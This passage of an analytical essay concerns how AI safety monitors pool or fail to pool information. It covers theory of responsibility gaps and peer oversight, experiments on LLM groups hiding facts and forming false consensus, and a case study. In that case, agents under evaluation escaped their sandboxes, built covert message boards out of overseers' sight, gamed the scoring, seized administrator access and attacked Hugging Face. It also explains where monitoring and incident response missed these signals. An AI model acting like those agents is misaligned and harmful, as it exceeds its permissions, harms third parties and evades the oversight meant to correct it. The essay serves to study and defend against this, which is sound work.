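The aggregator in the last row has no gaps and no diffusion because it decides alone. Avoiding gaps requires something like this, according to *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025). The paper covers decisions with two possible outcomes, in which every agent knows what the others have done so far. A procedure for such decisions has no gap for either outcome exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of events passes through a point at which one agent could guarantee either outcome. That agent can differ from one course of events to another.

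In one of their examples, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. The committee members are never individually responsible, but the dean always is, because the dean could have decided either way. A developer that leaves shutdown decisions to a panel of monitors is in the same position if it could have made the decisions itself. The theorem fails if there is a third possible outcome, because an agent may then be able to prevent each outcome without being able to guarantee any.

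Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove a related result for agents who act in turn and know every earlier action. A procedure without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, and with only two agents, one of them must be able to dictate the outcome from the start. However, not every elected dictatorship avoids diffusion. The US Congress can pass a bill whatever the President does, since it can override a veto. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress does not override, both are responsible for its failure, because either could have made it law. The result does not apply to paper ballots. A majority vote by ballot has neither a dictator nor diffusion, but it leaves gaps, as the two-vote rule shows.

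These theorems are less discouraging for monitoring than they may seem. Naumov and Tao's gap theorem requires somebody to be responsible for every outcome, good or bad, but a company mainly needs somebody to answer for harm. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) counts only bad outcomes and finds many procedures that have neither gaps nor diffusion and are not simply dictatorships. In its model, each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and knows all earlier actions.

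The order in which agents act can change who is responsible for a failure. In their example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition whose rules require a woman and a man from each team to wear the same colour at the opening ceremony. Each of them has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose without consulting each other and arrive in three different colours, nobody is responsible for their disqualification. If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, both men could have matched her, so responsibility is diffused between them. If Ann chooses last, she can match one of the men whatever they wear, so she alone is responsible. A monitoring team could likewise have one member act after the others have reported.

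But voting in a set order does not always help. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. The board could not have guaranteed clemency by itself either, because the governor might have refused. The same is true if the governor goes first. A shutdown that needs every monitor's consent has this problem whatever order they vote in.

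Jiang and Naumov also show that, even in this restricted setting, checking a procedure for gaps or diffusion is computationally intractable in general when a compact formula describes the procedure. Checking for gaps is easy if the procedure is small enough to write out in full as a tree, as a scheme with three monitors would be.

Sometimes nobody is responsible for an outcome, but somebody is responsible for the fact that nobody is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls this second-order responsibility. A conference reviewer who does not review a paper assigned to her is responsible for the missing review. If the committee chair never assigned the paper to anyone, the chair has second-order responsibility for the missing review. If the chair falls ill and nobody takes over, there is a second-order gap, and somebody may have third-order responsibility for it. When n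 agents each act once, in turn, and a bad outcome follows, somebody always has responsibility of some order up to n. A manager who never appointed an aggregator may have second-order responsibility for a hazard that no monitor could have stopped alone.

### Having several agents responsible on purpose

Diffusion of responsibility helps when one agent is unreliable, because a harm that either of two agents could have prevented happens only if both fail. Mohsen and Naumov therefore make shared responsibility a design goal. A procedure has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are counterfactually responsible for every harmful outcome. In their model, agents make decisions one at a time, and at most one agent controls each decision.

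The paper's main example has six factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its pollutant into one of two lakes, and each lake has four factories on its shore. The fish in a lake die only if all four dump there. The factories act in order from F1 to F6. An AI agent called Red decides for F1 and F4, Amber for F2 and F5, and Green for F3 and F6.

After the first three factories have acted, there are two possibilities:

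1. Each lake has received one load. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can receive more than three loads, and no fish die.
2. One lake has received two loads. Only that lake is still in danger, and the fish in it die only if both of the remaining factories on its shore dump there. Different agents control these two factories, and either agent could save the fish by choosing the other lake.

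So whenever fish die, two agents are responsible. This can also happen with only two agents in total. Suppose Pink controls the first three factories and Purple the last three. Each can prevent harm from the start by sending one load to each lake, so both are responsible if fish die.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that the decisions in any procedure with k-oversight can be reassigned to just k agents while preserving k-oversight. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such an assignment or shows that none exists. In an earlier version of the example, with three factories and three lakes, no assignment achieves two-oversight.

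Jiang and Naumov propose the design for groups of AI agents. Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and (k+1)-oversight protects against k agents that collude. Making more agents responsible may still make each one less careful, which is the bystander effect they warn about. Software may be less prone to this than people, but AI monitors tend to share errors, so two similar models may miss the same hazard. The theorem guarantees only that k agents could each have prevented the harm, not that their failures would be independent.

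The design also resembles the old security practice of requiring two people to approve a critical step. Whether this creates oversight depends on the step. If two people must approve sending model weights outside the company, either can refuse, and both are responsible if the weights escape. But if shutting down the rented machines also takes two approvals, neither person can guarantee a shutdown, and there may be a gap in responsibility. A company should therefore require joint approval for the dangerous action but let any one monitor take the protective one, unless needless shutdowns would be nearly as harmful as an escape.

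### When agents know only part of the situation

Most of these results assume that agents know everything that has happened so far, but the three monitors do not. Naumov and Tao's work on gaps is the exception. In one of their examples, Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob draws one without knowing which is which. Drawing the other straw would have changed the outcome, but it would be unfair to hold him responsible for his choice. They therefore hold an agent responsible only if the agent knew how to prevent the outcome, much as in their earlier definition of blameworthiness.

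With this requirement, gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships no longer match exactly. A procedure has no gaps if every course of events passes through a point at which one agent knows how to guarantee either outcome, but some gap-free procedures have no such point. Every gap-free procedure satisfies a weaker condition, in which the agent knows how to guarantee one outcome and has some way to guarantee the other, perhaps without knowing which action would do it. However, some procedures with gaps also satisfy this condition. Suppose the straws decide an election, and Bob may also withdraw. He knows he can lose by withdrawing, and one of the straws would make him win, but he doesn't know which. If he draws the losing straw, nobody is responsible for his defeat.

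The three monitors can avoid this kind of gap if the aggregator has enough access. Suppose the aggregator alone controls the shutdown, and count both an escape and a needless shutdown as harm. If the aggregator can open all three logs, it knows how to avoid harm in each of the eight states by opening the logs and shutting down the machines only if all three events have happened. If it does not do this and harm follows, it is responsible. But if it has to ask B and C, and they may refuse to answer, it has no strategy that avoids harm whatever they do. Since B and C do not control the shutdown, nobody is responsible.

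Peer oversight can also depend on what agents see. Mohsen and Naumov's definition lets an agent choose a different action at every decision point, so it assumes that the agent can tell those points apart. Suppose instead that each agent in the six-factory example sees only where its own factories dump. Pink and Purple are unaffected, because sending one load to each lake works whatever the other does. Red, Amber and Green lose their oversight. Amber can protect the two lakes that its factories can reach, but it can't tell whether Red and Green are about to kill the fish in the third. Red and Green have the same problem, so none of the three ever knows how to prevent harm altogether. If fish die, nobody is responsible in the sense that requires knowing how to prevent it.

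A confidentiality rule that keeps one log from the aggregator creates the same kind of gap as a colleague's refusal to answer. Jiang and Naumov's guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that agents know every earlier choice, although whoever made the rule would be a natural candidate for second-order responsibility.

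## How pooling fails in experiments

Even when a company has appointed an aggregator and permitted every disclosure, its monitors may not share what they know. Psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since the 1980s using hidden profiles, tasks in which the information every member has points to a wrong answer but the group's combined information points to the right one. Researchers now give these tasks to groups of language models, which fail in similar ways.

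### The hidden-profile design

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) uses an example in which four players must decide whether to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill.

| Fact | Who has it |
|---|---|
| A bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies | All four |
| A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers | All four |
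| A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where the school lacks privacy | All four |
| A mudslide blocks the trails to North Hill | All four |
| The river is just below the bridge | Player 1 |
| A dam upstream is about to release water | Player 2 |
| A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | Player 3 |
| A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | Player 4 |

From the shared facts alone, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But the water from the dam will flood the bridge, and the fire that stopped the truck has cut off the tunnel, so only the driveway to North Hill is still usable. The four players have distributed knowledge that North Hill is the right choice. As in the three-monitor example, each private fact matters mainly when combined with another player's, so the player who holds it has little reason to mention it. Nobody tells the players that their information differs.

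Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When some of it was split among the members so that the best candidate looked worse to each of them, only 18% did.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by two standard deviations, and groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared facts made better decisions. Li and colleagues found a smaller gap in their own tasks, with 96 people in groups of four. About 13% of participants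 chose correctly before a 15-minute chat and 39% afterwards, compared with 60% of those who had all the facts from the start.

### Why people repeat what everyone knows

One explanation is purely statistical and does not require anyone to be biased or secretive. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to only one member comes up 30% of the time, but a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). In a group of eight, the chance rises to 94% for a fact known to everyone and stays at 30% for a fact known to only one member.

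Another explanation is that people settle on a preference before the discussion starts. *Quality of group decisions by board members* argues from the 2012 meta-analysis that groups tend to stick with the option most members preferred beforehand. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) argued that people evaluate information in favour of their existing preference, so a disclosed fact may still have little effect.

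Repetition may also make shared facts more persuasive. Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) found that people were more likely to switch from a worse decision to a better one when nobody repeated the shared information. For language models, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* that a group's shared memory not present the number of agents who stated a fact as evidence for it unless their sources are independent. An aggregator that counts copied signals as separate ones also mistakes repetition for independent evidence.

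The explanations suggest different remedies. A longer discussion should eventually bring out unshared facts if the only problem is that they come up less often, but if members have already made up their minds, it may just give them more opportunities to agree.

### Groups of language models

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, mostly for groups of four agents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them. The researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own facts. They then tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, running each task ten times.

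Accuracy ranged from 8% to 22% across models before discussion and averaged 30% afterward, while single agents with all the facts averaged 81%. The low scores before discussion partly result from how the tasks were selected, so the important finding is how little discussion helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67% after discussion and 98% with full information. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower after discussion than with full information.

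Newer models show the same gap. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran the tasks with agents that spoke in a fixed order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, scored 8% before discussion and 43% after it, but 95% with all the facts.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 agents with different discussion lengths and group sizes. On three tasks, accuracy rose from 11% after five rounds to 23% after fifteen, then fell to 13% after twenty. They suggest that long discussions reinforce a mistaken consensus, but the figures are uncertain enough that the fall could be due to chance. The gain from discussion was 35 percentage points in groups of three and only 1 point in groups of seven. The decline was not steady, since groups of six gained 20 points. Each result for groups of more than four comes from only five tasks.

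### Not disclosing a fact

A group can fail because nobody discloses a crucial fact, nobody asks for it, the members don't combine it with other facts once they have it, or they settle on an answer too early. Final accuracy alone doesn't show which of these failures occurred, so researchers have varied particular parts of the process.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure alone by making every agent put all its facts in its first message. They compared this with two other changes on 18 tasks. In one, a "secretary" agent summarised what the others had disclosed in each round. In the other, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading answer might be wrong, then summarised the evidence and voted.

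| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Secretary summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Structured exchange, then a vote | 80% | 73% |
| All facts in the first message | 93% | 98% |

The agents nearly always chose correctly once all the facts were available, so their main difficulty was getting them into the discussion. The improvement may be smaller on other tasks, however, because there is less room for it. After ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17% on these 18 tasks but 55% across all 65.

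Asking agents to share information was less effective than making them share it. On the three tasks used to test discussion length, GPT-4.1 agents were 37% accurate when told that they might hold different information and 47% accurate when told to share everything. Agents that started with all the facts were 73% accurate.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) controls disclosure more directly, with a deck of 16 clue cards. Each card helps identify the correct answer among 12 possibilities, for example by ruling out K and E. Worker agents copy the cards they receive into a standard format, and the system checks each copy against the original. It then puts the valid copies into one table, which another agent uses to choose the answer.

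| Workers and cards | Decisive clues in the table | Tables that leave one answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers, two cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Three workers, four cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Four workers, four different cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With this procedure, Llama 3.1 8B was 58 percentage points more accurate than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B without it, with both using the same number of model calls. A stronger model may reason better about the cards it receives, but it cannot use cards it doesn't receive. The middle row also shows that some clues were redundant, since three-quarters of the decisive clues were usually enough. The three monitors' records have no such redundancy, because a single missing record always leaves two states possible.

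Agents may also disclose facts selectively. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, in August and September 2026. Models that reason before answering tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence for the correct one. The older GPT-4o mini more often disclosed enough evidence to settle the answer, but used that evidence less well.

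### Not asking for it

Communication theory explains why asking can be valuable. Suppose one agent has a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and another agent needs one of them. If the first agent doesn't know which entry the second needs, it must send on the order of 1,024 bits to be reliable. If the second agent can ask, it can identify the entry with ten bits and get the answer in one.

Chu and Shen (*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, 2026) tested this with a repair manual of 16 or 64 entries and messages limited to 64 tokens, the units of text that language models process. One agent knew an error code and the other had the manual. When the agent with the code asked first, two Qwen3.5 models each answered all 100 cases correctly. When no question was asked and a fixed rule sent as many entries as would fit, they answered 74 correctly. The difference disappeared when both agents knew the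 code from the start or when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit in the message. Asking is therefore most useful when there is too much information to send and only the recipient knows which part matters.

The models did not always ask, even when the procedure gave them a turn to do so. Google's Gemma 4 left the error code out of 32 of its 50 requests, and in that case asking first gave no advantage.

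Agents also need to know whom to ask. Stasser, Vaughan and Stewart (2000) reported that groups of people pooled information better when members knew who had access to what. In a separate test, Han compared valid public credentials, which showed each agent's expertise, with unreliable ones. DeepSeek V3.2 benefited greatly from valid credentials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing extra from them. Han's explanation is that a sufficiently capable model can work out whom to ask from the raw material. The test used transparent rules and only ten paired runs for each model, so it is weak evidence that capable models can do without a directory of expertise in a real company.

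### Not combining facts once they are available

Full-information tests isolate failures to combine facts, because the agents have nothing left to disclose. Chu and Shen sent Qwen3.5 27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact form, along with the error code. The model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly with a reasoning allowance of 4,096 tokens and all 25 with 32,768. The message was complete both times, so the three errors came from how the model used it. When the agent with the code asked first, the model answered all 25 correctly with the smaller allowance.

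Combining facts can be the harder part of a task. Babu and colleagues generated a second set of hidden-profile tasks about group travel plans. Across 12 models, groups that discussed their separate facts averaged 50%, while agents given all the facts at once, without discussion, averaged only 37%. Discussion apparently helped the models notice and connect facts they missed in a long list. This supports the earlier point that an aggregator with every record may still miss the hazard.

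A group can also answer correctly while its shared record contains errors. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) split medical and disaster information among agents, gave one agent misleading evidence, and put some misleading facts in the shared record. Across GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, the groups scored an average of 65% for answering the current question correctly, but 43% for ending up with an accurate record. They identified the misleading agent 14% of the time.

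The answers were often right because the question did not depend on the false facts. But when Wan and colleagues generated broader treatment plans from records that still contained errors, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with those based on the correct record. Even when all the evidence was reliable, splitting it among agents reduced the quality of the record by about 34%, compared with 7% and 12% for the answers in the two settings tested. A monitoring team may therefore handle one alert correctly but leave a record that misleads whoever investigates the next.

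### Stopping too early

Mansuri and colleagues study false consensus by comparing what each agent tells the group with what it answers when asked in private. They use three quantities:

- c is the probability that an agent who disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is the probability that an agent who does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- γ is the net rate at which visible disagreement leads agents to correct themselves.

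Suppose almost everyone has the wrong answer. In each round, the small number of agents who privately hold the right one is then multiplied by approximately

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority grows only if this factor is greater than 1, which requires c to be below γ / (γ + a). If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the group can recover if agents hide fewer than about 55% of their disagreements. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%. The more easily agents are won over by what they say in public, the more of their disagreements they have to voice for the group to recover.

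The experiments mostly fit this model. Agents hid more disagreement when told to value cohesion, and groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their limit. This pattern appeared on HiddenBench and two other sets of tasks but was unclear on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. When Mansuri and colleagues made agents always state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared.

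Preventing agents from hiding disagreement raised the gain from discussion only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models in that test, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. Models that reason before answering hid less disagreement but tended to adopt the majority's answer in private as well, and turning their reasoning off increased the gain. So telling agents to speak up may achieve little if they have already adopted the majority's answer privately. The private answers are themselves model outputs, and Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that they reveal what the model believes.

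### Steering the discussion

Consilience, the system that Babu and colleagues propose, tries to prevent several of these failures at once by controlling who speaks next and what they have to do. Each round has four steps:

1. Every agent reports how probable it considers each answer.
2. A controller summarises the discussion in six numbers, which cover uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence, length and premature consensus. The last of these is above zero when the group is more than 70% confident early on, although the latest message added little evidence.
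3. The controller chooses one of four requests. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, provide an undisclosed fact, or contribute after having said little.
4. Requests about disagreement go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. Requests for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least.

Across 12 models on HiddenBench, the best controller averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 26% for agents that spoke in a fixed order. It used rules with fixed thresholds and did slightly better than controllers that used a trained network or a language model. With these rules, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered every HiddenBench task in the evaluation correctly. Accuracy fell most when the controller no longer prompted quiet agents, which suggests that much of the benefit came from getting agents to disclose facts.

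The 83% was also 13 percentage points above the average for agents that had all the facts but no discussion. This gap is less surprising given that models, especially small ones, often fail to use all the facts in a single prompt. Consilience needs far more computation per message than ordinary discussion because it tries out every permitted request before choosing one. Its statistical guarantee limits how much worse the controller's choice is likely to be than the best available request, as measured by the six numbers, but does not ensure that the final answer is correct.

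Deliberate disagreement is a simpler remedy, but its effects vary. Li and colleagues report that making one of four GPT-4.1 agents argue against the others raised accuracy on three HiddenBench tasks from 23% to 49%. The same change reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that human groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than those in free discussion but had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the shared information is more misleading.

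### From choosing an answer to noticing a hazard

In at least one way, monitors have a harder task than the players in these experiments. The players know they have a decision to make and usually see a short list of options, one of which is right. Nobody tells monitor A that there is anything to ask about today's rental, let alone that the answer might be an escaped model. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often monitors would fail to ask.

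Hidden-profile experiments also leave out false alarms. In a hidden profile, the answer that looks best on the shared facts is always wrong, so a procedure that makes agents distrust the obvious answer will tend to raise their scores. In monitoring, the reassuring answer is nearly always right, so the same distrust could produce mostly false alarms, as the any-one rule did. A fair test for monitors would mix a few hidden hazards with many harmless cases and count both missed hazards and false alarms.

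The findings on weak clues are more directly relevant, because a record of one routine rental is a weak clue. Mansuri and colleagues found that agents hid the least disagreement on HiddenBench, where each private clue ruled out an option. Agents hid more when the answer depended on counting findings, so that one clue changed the total by only one, and the most on medical cases where the private clues were mostly neutral.

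The closest experiment to real monitoring is a sensor task by Chu and Shen. Three agents each see a reading that is right 70% of the time, along with the result of a shared inspection, and estimate the probability that a machine is in a certain state. With two Qwen3.5 models, a formula that combined the estimates and corrected for the shared result gave the exact pooled probability for all 32 patterns of observations. The formula works because the readings are independent given the machine's state. This favours combining estimates with a program rather than through discussion when the designers know how the monitors' evidence is related.

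Forced disclosure is also easier to arrange for monitors than for people in a meeting. A program can forward every record on the company's reporting list, so the monitors don't have to choose what to share, which HiddenBench agents did badly. But the evacuation example contains only eleven facts, and a company's logs may contain millions of entries.

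## How pooling fails in deployed AI monitoring

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident partly resembles the three-monitor example, because evidence of what the agents were doing was spread across several teams at OpenAI and at least five companies. However, OpenAI's own records already contained most of what anyone needed to know.

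The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can develop a working attack on vulnerable software. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to score, and some found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages.

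*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face.

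The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. The information the agents pooled included a false belief that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI used no such scorer.

### One agent or conversation at a time

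A monitor that reads one agent's transcript sees that agent's reasoning and actions, but not how many other agents are doing the same thing. On the message board, the agents pooled their findings far more readily than the language models in the hidden-profile experiments did. Wijk and colleagues classify more than 37,000 entries as sharing information or ideas and about 19,000 as questions or requests. One agent began assigning work to others, and 9 of the 30 agents sampled had at some point received an assignment that originated with it. A reviewer who read only one of those nine transcripts would have seen a request from another agent, but not the hundreds of other assignments the same agent had sent.

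But a reviewer could have raised an alarm without seeing all the evidence. After the incident, OpenAI ran the model that reviews risky actions in its coding product on some of the transcripts. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

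Neither system was monitoring these runs. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding agents rather than on research. At this level, the problem was a missing monitor and had little to do with pooling. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, with hindsight, and gives no false alarm rate for them, so readers can't work out how strong the evidence from a flag would have been.

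Some facts about the incident do not appear in any single transcript. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which suggests that impossible tasks led agents to use it. OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during training. Flagging every instance would not reveal this rise unless somebody also counted the flags over time.

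Reading one conversation at a time works worst when each conversation is harmless by itself. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used its Claude models for espionage by dividing the work into parts that looked harmless. This case is closer to the three-monitor example than anything in the Hugging Face incident. The developer is well placed to combine the parts because it can see all the conversations, even if none of its monitors can.

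One way to pool information is to summarise activity across conversations and accounts. In 2025 Anthropic described a method in which a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can look for harms visible only in aggregate. Click fraud is one such harm, since nobody can tell from a single click on an advertisement that it belongs to a scheme. The method has the same weakness that Tsitsiklis found in long chains of sensors. Each summary keeps only what seemed important at the time, so the first one may leave out the rental of a computer.

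Monitors that lack context can also block defenders. When Hugging Face's staff began to investigate the break-in, they sent logs full of attack commands to commercial AI models for analysis. The Stack reports that the providers' safety filters blocked these requests, and Hugging Face ended up running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The logs made the requests look like an attack, and the filters would have needed information about who was asking and why to distinguish a defender from an attacker.

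### Teams inside one company

People at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem four times before the company connected it with Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Responders, after a security alert | An ExploitGym run using the package store as a message board and as a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
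| 5 July | Responders, after the store had crashed | An unauthorised user and signs of administrator-level control | Took the store offline, rebuilt it, and restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Responders, after another security alert | Unusual activity by internal accounts, linked to ExploitGym | Began stopping the evaluation the same day |

The events of 27 June suggest that OpenAI's main problem was not a failure to pool information. The on-call responders had linked an alert about network activity to a particular evaluation and to the message board. They knew far more than monitor A, and what they knew was alarming by itself, but they judged that it did not justify a halt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly describes OpenAI as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals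 could have led to an earlier response.

The decision to restart the evaluations is a better candidate for a pooling failure, because people at OpenAI had information that its leaders lacked. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it in June. Yet OpenAI writes that, at the time of the restart, the board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

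In early July, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a flaw in the package store. It removed a password that the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Someone who also knew that the agents had been using the store to exchange messages might have watched for a new message board. The agents set one up on 8 July, the day after the evaluations restarted.

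It's less clear that better-informed leaders would have decided differently. The on-call staff in June knew about the board and let the run continue, and the leaders might have done the same. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the information didn't reach the leaders. The team that saw the board in May may have told nobody, perhaps because it had no channel for reporting it, or it may have told people who misjudged its importance. These two failures would need different remedies.

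No independent investigation has settled the matter. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start of the period they examined, but nearly all their data comes from 7 July or later. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation.

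OpenAI's new procedures address both possible failures. To improve visibility, the company is setting a common monitoring standard across its research systems and extending the monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation. A new protocol will specify which teams take part in a response and who may stop an activity. It will also treat unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, as a reason to escalate. This matters because the agents' messages did not fit clearly into the usual categories. A security team looks for intruders and an alignment team for misbehaving models, so in June each could have thought the board was the other's concern.

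Other changes concern how staff respond to alerts. Monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued although nobody had shown the alert to be false. The new rule sets a much lower threshold for intervention, and it will work only if false alarms are rare enough for staff to keep following it.

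Pooling worked at Hugging Face. According to SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, the company's detection system used language models to sort security records and flagged the break-in by correlating separate signals. Investigators then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. The aggregator was therefore partly a program, and all the records it combined were made within one organisation.

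The aggregator still needed people to respond. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face promises in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious signal will now reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

### Companies with different parts of the evidence

By 20 July, at least five companies held something relevant.

| Company | What it held |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts and messages, and files from an outside storage account that the agents had used |
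| Hugging Face | Records of the break-in, a list of credentials it had already replaced, the network name of OpenAI's package store, and the name of the same storage account |
| "Organization 1" (OpenAI does not name it) | The storage account itself |
| Modal, a cloud computing company | A customer's sandbox from which the agents had launched part of the attack |
| JFrog | A report, received on 6 July, of the earlier flaw in the package store |

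Some of this information was shared quickly. Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July, during the attack, to have the intruders locked out of the sandbox. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline of about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs on an external code sandbox that the agents had used and matched them with its own platform logs.

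OpenAI and Hugging Face took longer to compare their information. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, so the two companies talked without discovering that they were dealing with the same incident. In Boddy's terms, they did not share the question that their combined information would have answered. Hugging Face wanted to know who had attacked it, and OpenAI had no apparent reason to think it could help.

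OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection three days later, almost by accident. OpenAI's responders were investigating the alert of 19 July when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the storage account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also turned up OpenAI's package store and the same storage account.

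The match between credentials was the weakest evidence of the three, because the agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the public internet, where other intruders could have found them too. OpenAI writes only that this match made a common incident possible. The name of OpenAI's own package store is much harder to explain any other way, and the shared storage account made coincidence even less likely. All three matches were exact, so the companies did not have to compare their suspicions or interpret each other's logs.

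OpenAI could have identified the hazard without Hugging Face. Agents had posted Hugging Face users' credentials on the message board on 10 July, and credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July. The board was on OpenAI's own equipment, and the agents' transcripts described what they were doing with the credentials. One person or program reading these records as they arrived could have discovered the attack while it was going on, but nobody had read them, so OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence.

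The reports show an unread record at OpenAI, a mistaken judgement in June, and leaders in early July who probably lacked information that other staff had. They do not show distributed knowledge of the kind in the three-monitor example. Pooling between the companies was delayed, but the delay began after the attack had ended, so comparing their information earlier could not have prevented the break-in.

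If the two companies had made the connection on 17 July, OpenAI would have had two days to look for material that the earlier agents had left behind, and might have prevented a later breach. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, based on a different model, found some of this material and used it to regain administrator access to the package store. Other agents gained control of part of OpenAI's wider research infrastructure on the same day. OpenAI's responders later disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

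AI developers have a more formal arrangement for exchanging information. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hugging Face was not among them, so the exchange that mattered in July 2026 took place outside this arrangement.

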